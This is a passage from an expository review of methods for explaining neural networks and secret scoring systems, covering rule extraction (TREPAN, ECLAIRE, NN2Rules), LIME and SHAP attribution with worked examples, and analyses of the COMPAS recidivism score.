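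Some theory supports the use of queries. Craven cites a 1993 proof by Bshouty that, when all features are binary, a learner that can submit queries can efficiently learn any function that a decision tree of moderate size represents. At the time, nobody knew how to do this in general from random examples alone. The proof covers a different algorithm, whose output isn't a tree, and it doesn't guarantee efficient learning if the network's function needs an enormous tree.

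### The comparison

Craven divided each dataset into ten parts and, for each part, trained networks on the other nine and tested them on that one. The averages were as follows.

| | Promoters: MofN-sws | Promoters: TREPAN | NETtalk: MofN-sws | NETtalk: TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the network (%) | 89.3 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.1 |
| Accuracy on the task (%) | 88.9 | 89.1 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
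| Number of rules | 8.2 | 6.7 | 17.5 | 15.2 |
| Conditions listed | 119.6 | 119.7 | 661.9 | 71.7 |

The last row counts the conditions in TREPAN's trees before their conversion to rules, which would repeat the upper tests in many rules. (For MofN-sws on NETtalk, the thesis elsewhere gives 616.1 conditions. That figure fits its stated difference of 108, so 661.9 is probably a misprint.)

TREPAN had higher fidelity on both tasks, but only the difference on promoters, about 11 of the 468 sequences, was statistically significant. On NETtalk, the methods differed more in length, with TREPAN's trees listing roughly a ninth as many conditions as MofN's rules. All the networks in this test were trained with soft weight-sharing, which suits MofN, so the set-up did not favour TREPAN.

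The networks were 92.1 per cent accurate on promoters and 87.0 per cent on NETtalk. Both methods lost some of that accuracy but still did better than C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned trees directly from the data and reached 83.1 and 80.9 per cent. The networks had evidently learned something that C4.5 missed, and both methods preserved part of it.

TREPAN also did well on other tasks, though its promoter results varied. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) reports a fidelity of 95.9 per cent for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, 94.1 for diagnosing heart disease, 92.4 for recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and 85.7 for promoters. The trees averaged between 9 and 12 tests and were more accurate on all four tasks than trees learned directly from the data, although the advantage on promoters was not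 significant.

In the thesis, Craven allowed larger trees and ten times as many inputs per node, and promoter fidelity rose to 89.1 per cent. With the networks trained by soft weight-sharing, it was 91.7 per cent. TREPAN's fidelity on this one task therefore varied by six points depending on the settings and the networks, more than twice the gap between TREPAN and MofN-sws.

Promoters were difficult because the networks gave substantial weight to many of the 57 positions, and a short tree can't include them all. One promoter tree in the thesis first checks whether at least 4 of 10 conditions hold, such as "T at position −36" or "A at position −33". Later tests in the same tree include one with 17 conditions and one that requires at least 5 of 18. Craven measured comprehensibility by counting tests and conditions, and a reader may well doubt that a 5-of-18 test is easy to understand.

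### Why the weights gave poorer rules

Craven lists several limitations of inside methods but didn't test which of them caused the lower scores. One is that they treat hidden units as either on or off. Suppose two hidden units each have an activation of 0.4, and the output unit turns on when their sum exceeds 0.7. Their sum is 0.8, so the output is on. Rounding both hidden units to "off" turns the output off, and no later step that works from the rounded values can correct the error.

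Rules for single units also mean little when a feature is spread across many of them. The rule set tends to grow with the network, even when the larger network's function is no more complicated. The long NETtalk rule sets fit this explanation. TREPAN avoids these problems because its trees test only inputs, and the limit on their size doesn't depend on the number of hidden units.

Looking inside does narrow the search for rules. With n on-off inputs there are 3ⁿ possible rules made of "and" conditions, since each input can be on, off or absent from the rule. For a single unit, the sign of each weight shows which way that input pushes, so a rule need only include the input in one form or leave it out. That reduces the number of possible rules from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 59,049 to 1,024 for ten inputs, but only for one unit at a time.

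### Agreement on real and altered inputs

Two tasks and small networks are a narrow basis for ranking the two approaches. Craven, who made the comparison, also developed TREPAN, although he had developed MofN-sws several years earlier. MofN may not be the best representative of inside methods, because it uses training examples to delete weights and then retrains the biases, so its rules partly describe an altered network.

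A more basic limitation is that Craven measured fidelity on held-out examples from the original datasets, so the scores provide little evidence about the effect of changing only one base in a DNA sequence. TREPAN queries the network on many artificial inputs while it builds the tree, but the final score does not include such inputs.

Fidelity on ordinary cases can conflict with fidelity on altered ones, as may have happened when Craven applied TREPAN to networks that diagnosed faults on telephone lines. TREPAN's fidelity was 89.3 per cent with queries and over 95 per cent when it used only the network's answers on the training data. The features in this task depend strongly on one another, but TREPAN drew them mostly independently, so it produced many combinations that don't occur on real lines. It then used part of its limited tree on those combinations.

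Craven reasonably treats this as a failure of sampling and proposes more realistic models of the data. But the tree built with queries may have better predicted the network's response to unusual combinations. Nobody checked, so the lower score doesn't show which tree more accurately describes what the network responds to.

On three other tasks (heart disease, NETtalk and promoters), leaving out the queries clearly lowered fidelity, even though all the test examples were real. On protein coding, which had 20,000 examples, queries made little difference.

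The best evidence that a TREPAN tree can stay faithful to its network under new conditions comes from a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. Other researchers had trained the network without intending to extract rules from it. Craven built a tree with four tests from data on downward traffic. The tree matched 89.4 per cent of the network's decisions for new downward traffic, and 90.8 and 91.9 per cent when the simulation added different amounts of upward traffic. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. The tree was therefore a good guide to decisions where the network rated one action clearly higher, though these comparisons did not test the effect of changing one input at a time.

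### Rules from deeper networks

Most early inside methods assumed a single hidden layer. DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen introduced in 2016, works backwards through several. It first learns a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the last hidden layer, then turns the tree into rules with conditions such as "h₃ is above 0.6". For each condition, it learns another tree from the layer below, and it repeats this process down to the inputs.

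DeepRED can produce too many rules when it combines the layers. If a rule has five conditions, and the layer below offers ten alternative rules for each, substitution can produce 10⁵ = 100,000 rules. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this with a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. For each of these rules, it then marks the training examples that meet all the conditions and learns new rules that predict those marks from the inputs. Because it handles each rule as a whole, the numbers of new rules add instead of multiplying. ECLAIRE then pools the rules from all the layers and decides by majority vote.

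ECLAIRE uses the network's activations, so it counts as decompositional, but at both steps it learns from labelled examples much as an outside method does. Its final rules connect inputs to outputs, and the vote among them doesn't explain how one layer feeds the next. Any advantage it has is therefore in fidelity to the network's answers.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with PedC5.0, an outside method that relabels the training data with the network's answers, then fits rules to the relabelled data. They tested both methods on an artificial puzzle (XOR), two predictions about breast tumours, two particle-physics problems (MAGIC and MiniBooNE) and recognition of the 26 letters.

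| Task | Fidelity: PedC5.0 (%) | Fidelity: ECLAIRE (%) | Rules: PedC5.0 | Rules: ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0 | 91.4 | 1 | 87 |
| Tumour subtype (immunohistochemical) | 93.0 | 94.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Tumour subtype (histological) | 89.3 | 89.4 | 13 | 30 |
| MAGIC | 85.4 | 87.4 | 58 | 396 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1 | 94.6 | 151 | 1,485 |
| Letters | 60.3 | 55.7 | 468 | 1,219 |

Here the inside method has higher fidelity on five of the six tasks, the reverse of Craven's result, but it produces two to ten times as many rules on the five practical tasks. Except on XOR, its leads are only 0.1 to 2 points, comparable to the variation between repetitions. On the histological task, 91.3 per cent of the samples belong to one class, so always predicting that class might have done about as well as either method. A variant of DeepRED did worse than ECLAIRE on every task and averaged 9,150 rules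 on XOR.

The large gap on XOR reflects a limitation of PedC5.0 more than a limitation of outside access. Each input has ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Neither number is informative by itself, so a tree learner with 1,000 examples finds nothing to split on. Someone who can choose the inputs could move the first number from 0.2 to 0.8, hold the other nine fixed, and see the answer change almost every time. The same change to the fifth number would rarely change the answer. PedC5.0 makes no new queries, so it never runs this experiment. TREPAN makes queries, but it also starts each test from the best single condition, so it might have trouble at the first split.

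Some networks allow exact extraction from inside. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes a method for networks whose inputs are all categorical and whose output is one of two classes. It handles ReLU units, now the usual choice, which output their net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a unit is linear within each region of the input space, so the method can track the regions from layer to layer and list those that lead to each answer.

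In their example, a network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The first hidden unit's activation is 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and 0 for every other tomato. The second unit has different weights but gives the same activations. The output is "ripe" when the two activations add up to at least 1, which gives the rule "red, and medium or big". Six queries would give the same rule, since there are only six combinations of colour and size. But this method, like Thrun's interval method, can also cover inputs that nobody has submitted.

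There can be too many exact rules to read. Lal and Mithal speed up the search by requiring each rule to fix the first feature, then the second, and so on, without skipping any. If a network depended only on the last of ten two-valued features, its rules for one answer would have to go through all 512 combinations of the other nine, even though one sentence could describe the same behaviour. Lal and Mithal say that inside methods generally have higher fidelity than outside methods but are harder to understand, which fits the ECLAIRE results but not Craven's.

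### Recent work and the size of rules

The results published in 2025 and 2026 don't settle which approach is better. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracted rules with accuracies between 92.6 and 94 per cent from networks with accuracies between 95.1 and 96.3 per cent. It describes its results as high-fidelity, but accuracy figures don't determine how often the rules and the network agree. If a network is right on 96.3 per cent of cases and its rules are right on 94 per cent of the same cases, the two could agree on anywhere from 90.3 to 97.7 per cent of them.

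Whether these methods scale is also still disputed. ECLAIRE's running time grows polynomially with the amount of data and the size of the network, whereas DeepRED's can grow exponentially. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) nevertheless groups both with methods that typically work only on very small networks, and proposes to combine the efficiency of outside methods with the faithfulness of inside ones. ECLAIRE's results partly support both views. On its largest dataset, with 130,065 examples, it took about 49 minutes on a laptop, which is manageable. But the network had only five hidden layers, the widest with 128 units, and ECLAIRE already needed nearly 1,500 rules to explain it.

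Other researchers design the network so that rules are easier to extract. *Bern2Edge* (2026) derives rules from the shape of a special kind of activation function. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), the network is itself a logical formula when all its units meet a stated condition, so reading off the formula involves no approximation. The paper says that extracting rules after training always loses some fidelity. NN2Rules is a counterexample, but the claim is true of most methods that produce short rules. With these designs, researchers also give up the original aim of explaining any existing network.

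Craven's ranking therefore holds for MofN-sws and TREPAN on those two tasks, but not for inside and outside methods in general. ECLAIRE reversed the ranking, though against a weaker outside method that made no new queries. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares surrogate models with rule extraction, but it does so on random forests, which are collections of decision trees, so its results wouldn't settle the question for neural networks.

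Outside methods face the same limit on size. In *ReasonX* (2026), a tree three levels deep agreed with a model built by XGBoost, another method that combines many decision trees, on 92.1 per cent of held-out cases. A deeper tree could agree more often, but its rules would be more complex. This is the same trade-off as in Rudin's objection. Better access to the network doesn't remove it, because if the function has thousands of exceptions, a complete set of rules has to include them, whether the rules come from weights or queries.

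## Explaining a single prediction with LIME and SHAP

Someone who asks about one output, such as a loan refusal, only needs to know how the network behaves around one input. That behavior may be simple even when the whole function isn't. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for this. Both produce a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each feature contributed to the output, and both can work from queries alone. Whether the scores describe causes depends on which inputs the explainer submits and how the method combines the outputs.

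### LIME: a linear model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then takes four steps:

1. Make altered copies of the input by removing randomly chosen parts, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches.
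2. Submit each copy to the model and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the parts present, minimising the weighted sum of squared errors. A limit on the number of parts keeps the explanation short.

The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.

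The five-input perceptron shows how much the weights matter. It outputs 1 when x₁ is on and at least two of these conditions hold: x₂ is on, x₃ is on, x₅ is off. At (1,1,1,0,0) three inputs are on, so there are eight possible copies, including the original. The perceptron outputs 1 only for the original, the copy without x₂ and the copy without x₃. If the sample contains each copy once, the scores are as follows.

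| Effect on the weight of removing one more input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Falls to a half | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Falls to a tenth | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

As the weights concentrate on the original input, the scores approach 1, 0 and 0, which are the scores from changing one input at a time. The choice of σ therefore affects whether x₂ seems to matter. Input x₅ gets no score for any σ, because this procedure only removes parts that are present, and x₅ is already off.

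LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Users can check such a score by deleting the word and running the classifier on the post again.

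Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the chosen parts may be unsuitable for explaining the prediction. For example, no list of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned images "retro". Second, the model may be far from linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled copies and reporting the result to the user. This partly answers Afroogh and colleagues' objection that a surrogate is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown", because the explainer can measure the error on the copies. The error may be larger, though, on inputs that the sampling never produces.

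### SHAP: sharing out the output

SHAP takes its scores from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members, based on what each adds to every possible smaller team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings. For a model with a set F of n features, the score of feature i is

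φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. If the features are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the average change in the output when feature i is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

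We return to the perceptron at (1,1,1,0,0) and assume that leaving an input out means switching it off. x₁, x₂ and x₃ can then be switched on in six orders. Switching on x₁ changes the output to 1 unless x₁ comes first, so it does this in four of the six orders. x₂ does so only in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, and x₃ only in the order x₁, x₃, x₂. The scores are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. x₅ gets 0 because it is already off, so leaving it out changes nothing.

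Leaving an input out could instead mean averaging over its possible values. If each input is on half the time, independently of the others, the scores are about 0.41 for x₁, 0.11 each for x₂, x₃ and x₅, and 0 for x₄. They add up to 0.75, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.25. x₅ now gets a positive score for being off. Both sets of scores are correct, but they compare the input with different alternatives.

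Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores and a base value must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A missing feature must score 0 (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its score must not fall (consistency). With its usual weights, LIME can violate local accuracy and consistency. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP closest to LIME, fits the same kind of linear model with weights that make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. Because the number of combinations doubles with every feature, Kernel SHAP normally uses a sample of them.

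However, the proof doesn't specify what v(S) should be. Most models require a value for every input, so someone has to choose replacement values for the features left out of S.

### Two features that always agree

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output conditional on the known values. For example, if the known feature is an income of 20,000, the other features come from people with that income. Because this average is hard to compute, they approximate it by treating the features as independent and drawing the missing values from the data regardless of the known values. The two procedures give the same result when the features are independent, but not otherwise.

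*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows the difference. A model has two binary features. Half the cases in the data are (0,0) and half are (1,1), so the features always agree. The model outputs the first feature's value and ignores the second. To explain its output at (1,1), we need four values of v.

| Features known | v when set independently | v when conditioned on the data |
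|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The procedures differ only in the third row. If we set x₂ to 1 and draw x₁ independently, x₁ is 1 half the time and the average output stays at 0.5. If we condition on x₂ being 1, every case with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the average is 1.

The features can be revealed in two orders. With independent setting, x₁ raises the value by 0.5 in both orders and x₂ never changes it, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. With conditioning, whichever feature comes first raises the value by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25.

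Querying the model at (1,0) and (0,1) shows which scores are causal. The outputs are 1 and 0, so changing x₂ has no effect. The scores of 0.5 and 0 reflect this, while the scores of 0.25 and 0.25 give half the credit to x₂, which the model does not use. A model that output x₂ instead would also get 0.25 and 0.25, because conditioning uses only the model's outputs on (0,0) and (1,1).

### Independent or realistic inputs?

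Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent setting is the right definition, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number typed into the model. The real features may influence one another in unknown ways, but the typed-in numbers are the direct causes of the output, and an explainer can set each separately. In Pearl's notation, the average output after setting the features in S is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], which is what independent setting computes. The features outside S keep their usual relations with one another, but not with those in S. On this view, the early SHAP software computed the right quantity even though its underlying theory specified a different one, and later attempts to improve the approximation made the scores worse.

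Their experiments are less persuasive than this argument. They used linear models and took the correct score to be the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Independent setting came closer than conditioning to this standard on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human activity. But the standard is the score that independent setting gives for a linear model, so conditioning couldn't have done better.

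Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the opposite side. They warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model, and extend Kernel SHAP to account for dependence. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) also argues against explanations that use unrealistic inputs, and offers two ways to compute scores without them. (The "data manifold" is roughly the set of inputs that could really occur.)

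With real data, setting features independently can test the model on combinations that never occur, such as an age of 20 with 25 years of employment. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

Suppose a different model outputs 1 only when both binary features are on. It gives the same outputs as the model that copies x₁ on (0,0) and (1,1), the only inputs in the training data, so training could have produced either model. At (1,1), independent setting gives the new model scores of 0.25 and 0.25, compared with 0.5 and 0 for the copying model. The scores reflect a real difference between the models, but the models differ only on inputs that no real case has yet produced. Someone can deliberately build a model to behave differently on such inputs, so that its scores misrepresent how it treats real cases.

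*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) proposes choosing between the two procedures by purpose, since neither is right for every use. A survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), similarly recommends independent setting for debugging and causal questions, and conditioning for measuring how informative a feature is in the observed data. This division is sensible. Someone who asks what the model responds to is asking a causal question, so they need independent setting, with a warning about which inputs were unrealistic.

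The survey also describes a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but uses only realistic combinations. In the two-feature example, these would be only (0,0) and (1,1), which can't separate the two features' effects.

Aas and colleagues also propose scoring dependent features as a group. The pair x₁ and x₂ then scores 0.5 under either procedure, but the score no longer shows which of the two the model uses. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another reason to group features by proving that separate scores can't represent some very simple functions when the features include one correlated group.

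Even when a method conditions on the data, it can give a non-zero score to a feature that has no statistical link with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME and both versions of SHAP do this for suppressor variables, such as age in the earlier loan example.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object to black-box attribution more generally. They argue that when features are strongly correlated, importance can be divided among them in several ways, only one of which matches the model. They add that the model may contain nothing that corresponds to the scores, which would make the scores a rationalisation. The first problem arises for anyone who queries only realistic inputs, but the query (1,0) solves it in the two-feature example. Lobet and Chiaromonte accept that enough queries could in theory give a good approximation,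 but point to the computation this would take. They are right that the scores may not correspond to anything in the model's mechanism, but a Shapley value only summarises the network's outputs for many inputs.

### What a SHAP score cannot tell

Even a correctly computed average may not answer the question someone has. A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of 0 doesn't imply that the feature is irrelevant, although people often read scores this way.

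Suppose two models approve loans based only on income. Half of past applicants earned 20,000 and half earned 60,000, and a new applicant earns 40,000. The models give these approval scores, which change steadily between the incomes shown.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60,000 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both models give past applicants an average of 0.3 and the new applicant 0.5, so the SHAP score for income is 0.2 in both. Yet a higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. A score of 0 can be just as misleading. If approval rose in a straight line from 0 at 20,000 to 1 at 60,000, this applicant's income would score 0 because it is exactly average, even though any increase would help.

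*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline population. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

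The theorem also assumes that the baseline population includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. A user who sees only the score therefore can't reliably tell whether the output rises or falls with the feature, or whether it responds to the feature at all. For any test based on the score, the guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, so the test is guaranteed to do no better than guessing without looking at the model by this measure.

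This is a worst-case result, and explanation methods might work better on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and gradient methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

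SHAP compares an applicant's income with the incomes of a population, and 0.2 is the correct result of that comparison. The failure arises when someone uses the score to judge whether a small rise in income would help. The effect of a small rise depends on how the model behaves near the applicant's current income, but the score also depends on how the model behaves at the distant incomes in the baseline population.

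Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by direct queries. To find out whether the output responds to income between 38,000 and 42,000, one can submit incomes in that range and look for a change. The queries are guaranteed to find a change only if there is a limit on how sharply the output can vary, since otherwise it could jump and return between two of them. If L is the largest possible rate of change, δ the size of the range and ε the change that matters, n random queries detect a response to one feature with a probability of at least

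1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

They never show a response that isn't there. With L = 1, a range of 5 per cent and a change of 1 per cent, five queries give a probability of 92 per cent. For ten features that may vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give a probability of over 90 per cent. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits narrow questions. Its advantage over SHAP is that it uses every query on the question asked, without mixing in behaviour elsewhere.

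### A test with known causes

Researchers can calculate how far each input to a Boolean formula, which combines true-or-false variables with operators such as AND and OR, was responsible for the output. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) generated ten random formulae for each number of variables from three to ten. They trained a network on each formula until it was 100 per cent accurate, then explained its output for every possible input.

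They used the degree of responsibility, a measure based on actual causation. An input's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before the output depends on that input. For the perceptron at (1,1,1,0,0), x₁ has a responsibility of 1 because switching it off changes the output immediately. The inputs x₂, x₃ and x₅ each have a responsibility of 1/2 because one other input must change first, and x₄ has a responsibility of 0.

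The study then measured how far each method's scores diverged from these responsibilities, where 0 means a perfect match. Monotonic formulae use only AND and OR, so turning an input on can never turn the output off. Non-monotonic formulae also use NOT and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The results for ten variables were as follows.

| Method | Access | Monotonic | Non-monotonic |
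|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | Outside | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | Inside | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Shapley values | Outside | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| Kernel SHAP | Outside | 0.206 | 0.303 |

XOR shows how Shapley values can go wrong. At (1,1) its output is 0, and switching off either input changes the output to 1, so both inputs are fully responsible. If leaving an input out means switching it off, the first input added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second lowers it back to 0. Each input therefore contributes +1 in one order and -1 in the other. Averaging cancels these contributions and gives each input a Shapley value of 0, even though the separate queries show that both inputs matter.

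B-ReX, the most accurate method, also uses only the model's outputs. It masks blocks of inputs, looks for the smallest combination that makes the output depend on a block, and divides the important blocks further. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues designed it to estimate degrees of responsibility, which gives it an advantage in a test that uses responsibility as the correct answer. Even for the perceptron, Shapley values based on evenly mixed inputs give x₁ 54 per cent of the total credit, while the responsibility measure gives it 40 per cent, although both identify the same four inputs as relevant. SHAP's results therefore diverge partly because it divides credit differently. The study ran the competing methods at their default settings and didn't test LIME. Still, on these networks an outside method came closer to the chosen causal standard than several methods with internal access.

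### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

For most real models, nobody knows the correct scores, so Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test whether an explanation contains enough information to reproduce the model's outputs. For SHAP and LIME, they explain many training cases and draw a curve of each feature's average score at each value. To predict the output for a new case, they read one number from each curve and add them up. Apart from an overall constant, they fit nothing to the outputs, so a good prediction has to come from the explanation.

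The researchers used 13 real datasets, nine artificial designs and four kinds of model, including neural networks. On the real data, the SHAP curves reproduced 79.8 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs, and the LIME curves 54.0 per cent. LIME's result rose to 76.2 per cent when they rescaled its curves to fit, which means much of LIME's error was in the size of the effects. Partial dependence, an older method that sets one feature to each value in turn and averages the outputs, reached 70.2 per cent. SHAP did better than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets, but slightly worse on all five artificial designs with independent features, where partial dependence is provably the best sum of single-feature curves.

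Selbæk and Hammer also measured how well the predictors identified the true outcome, using AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original models (average) | 0.917 |
| Spline model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Predictor built from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
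| Predictor built from LIME | 0.845 |

The spline model is interpretable because it adds up one smooth curve per feature. Selbæk and Hammer think that these results count somewhat against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, because the original models are more accurate and the SHAP curves convey nearly as much as the spline model does. But the results also support Rudin's advice, because someone who reads the SHAP curves gets no more predictive information than the spline model provides, and the spline model's curves are exactly how it makes its predictions. The original models' advantage of 0.017 comes largely from combinations of features, which neither set of curves can show. Whether that advantage justifies using a model that is harder to explain depends on how serious its errors are.

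This test can't show whether the scores are causal, because it uses real cases. In the two-feature example, the scores from setting features independently and the scores from conditioning both reproduce the model perfectly on (0,0) and (1,1). At (1,0), the first set gives 1, which is correct, and the second gives 0.5. On the real datasets, Selbæk and Hammer found that the two versions of SHAP for tree-based models differed by only 0.0004 on a scale where 1 is perfect reproduction.

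## Secret scores: COMPAS and a European credit ruling

People who study a commercial scoring system from outside often have only records of real cases, because the owner doesn't let them submit inputs. Two disputes show the consequences. One is about COMPAS, a score that American courts and jails use to predict reoffending. The other, about an Austrian credit score, reached the European Union's highest court. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, neither system is a neural network. COMPAS appears to be an ordinary statistical formula, and the judgment in the Austrian case refers only to a "mathematical formula". They are black boxes because their owners keep the calculations secret. A secret neural network would raise the same problem of access and would also be harder for its owner to explain.

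### ProPublica's records

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where officials used it to help decide whom to release before trial. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software produces scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, named some of the factors, such as education and employment, but called the calculations proprietary.

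The reporters therefore worked from records, as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. The data included each person's age, sex, race, charges and scores, but not their answers about work, education or drug use.

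One finding was that the scores' errors differed by race. Among defendants with no new offence within two years, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score. Northpointe preferred to measure what share of people with a given rating go on to reoffend. On that measure the groups were close, with 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffending.

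These percentages describe how the scores turned out for each group but don't show what the scores depend on. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) found in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that a model using only a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

To find out whether race still mattered among otherwise similar defendants, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 records. This is a formula that adds up a number for each characteristic and converts the total s into a probability, here the probability of a medium or high score:

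s = −1.526 + 0.477 (if black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior offences) + …

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The remaining terms cover sex, the seriousness of the charge, other racial groups, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The regression is a surrogate for COMPAS because it approximates the scores using different inputs. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for the other factors. The coefficients show which defendants this figure is accurate for. The table applies the coefficients to men charged with a felony who did not reoffend.

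| Defendant | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 45, no prior offences | 17.9% | 25.9% | 1.45 |
| Under 25, five prior offences | 75.5% | 83.3% | 1.10 |

The 45 per cent figure matches the first row. For defendants who were already likely to get a higher score, the same race coefficient makes a much smaller proportional difference.

### How an effect of age can look like an effect of race

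Rudin and colleagues started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. Its formula for the risk of violent reoffending amounts to:

score = w₁V + w₂E + w₃N − w₄A − w₅F

A is the defendant's current age and F is their age at first arrest. V is a subscale for past violence, E for work and education, and N for past noncompliance. Each subscale combines several items. The weights, w₁ to w₅, are undisclosed. The formula has no term for race. Read literally, it lowers the score by the same amount for each extra year of age.

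Rudin and colleagues couldn't submit two ages and compare the results, so they looked for people with no known criminal history before their current arrest, whose scores should depend almost entirely on age. Other items should only raise the score, so these people should have the lowest scores for their age. If the guide's formula were right, their scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.

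Both scores fell with age, and they fell faster among younger people. The violence score, before its conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, fell by about 0.205 per year up to age 22, 0.070 per year from 22 to 35, 0.040 from 35 to 48, and 0.026 after that. The general score's rate of decline varied less with age.

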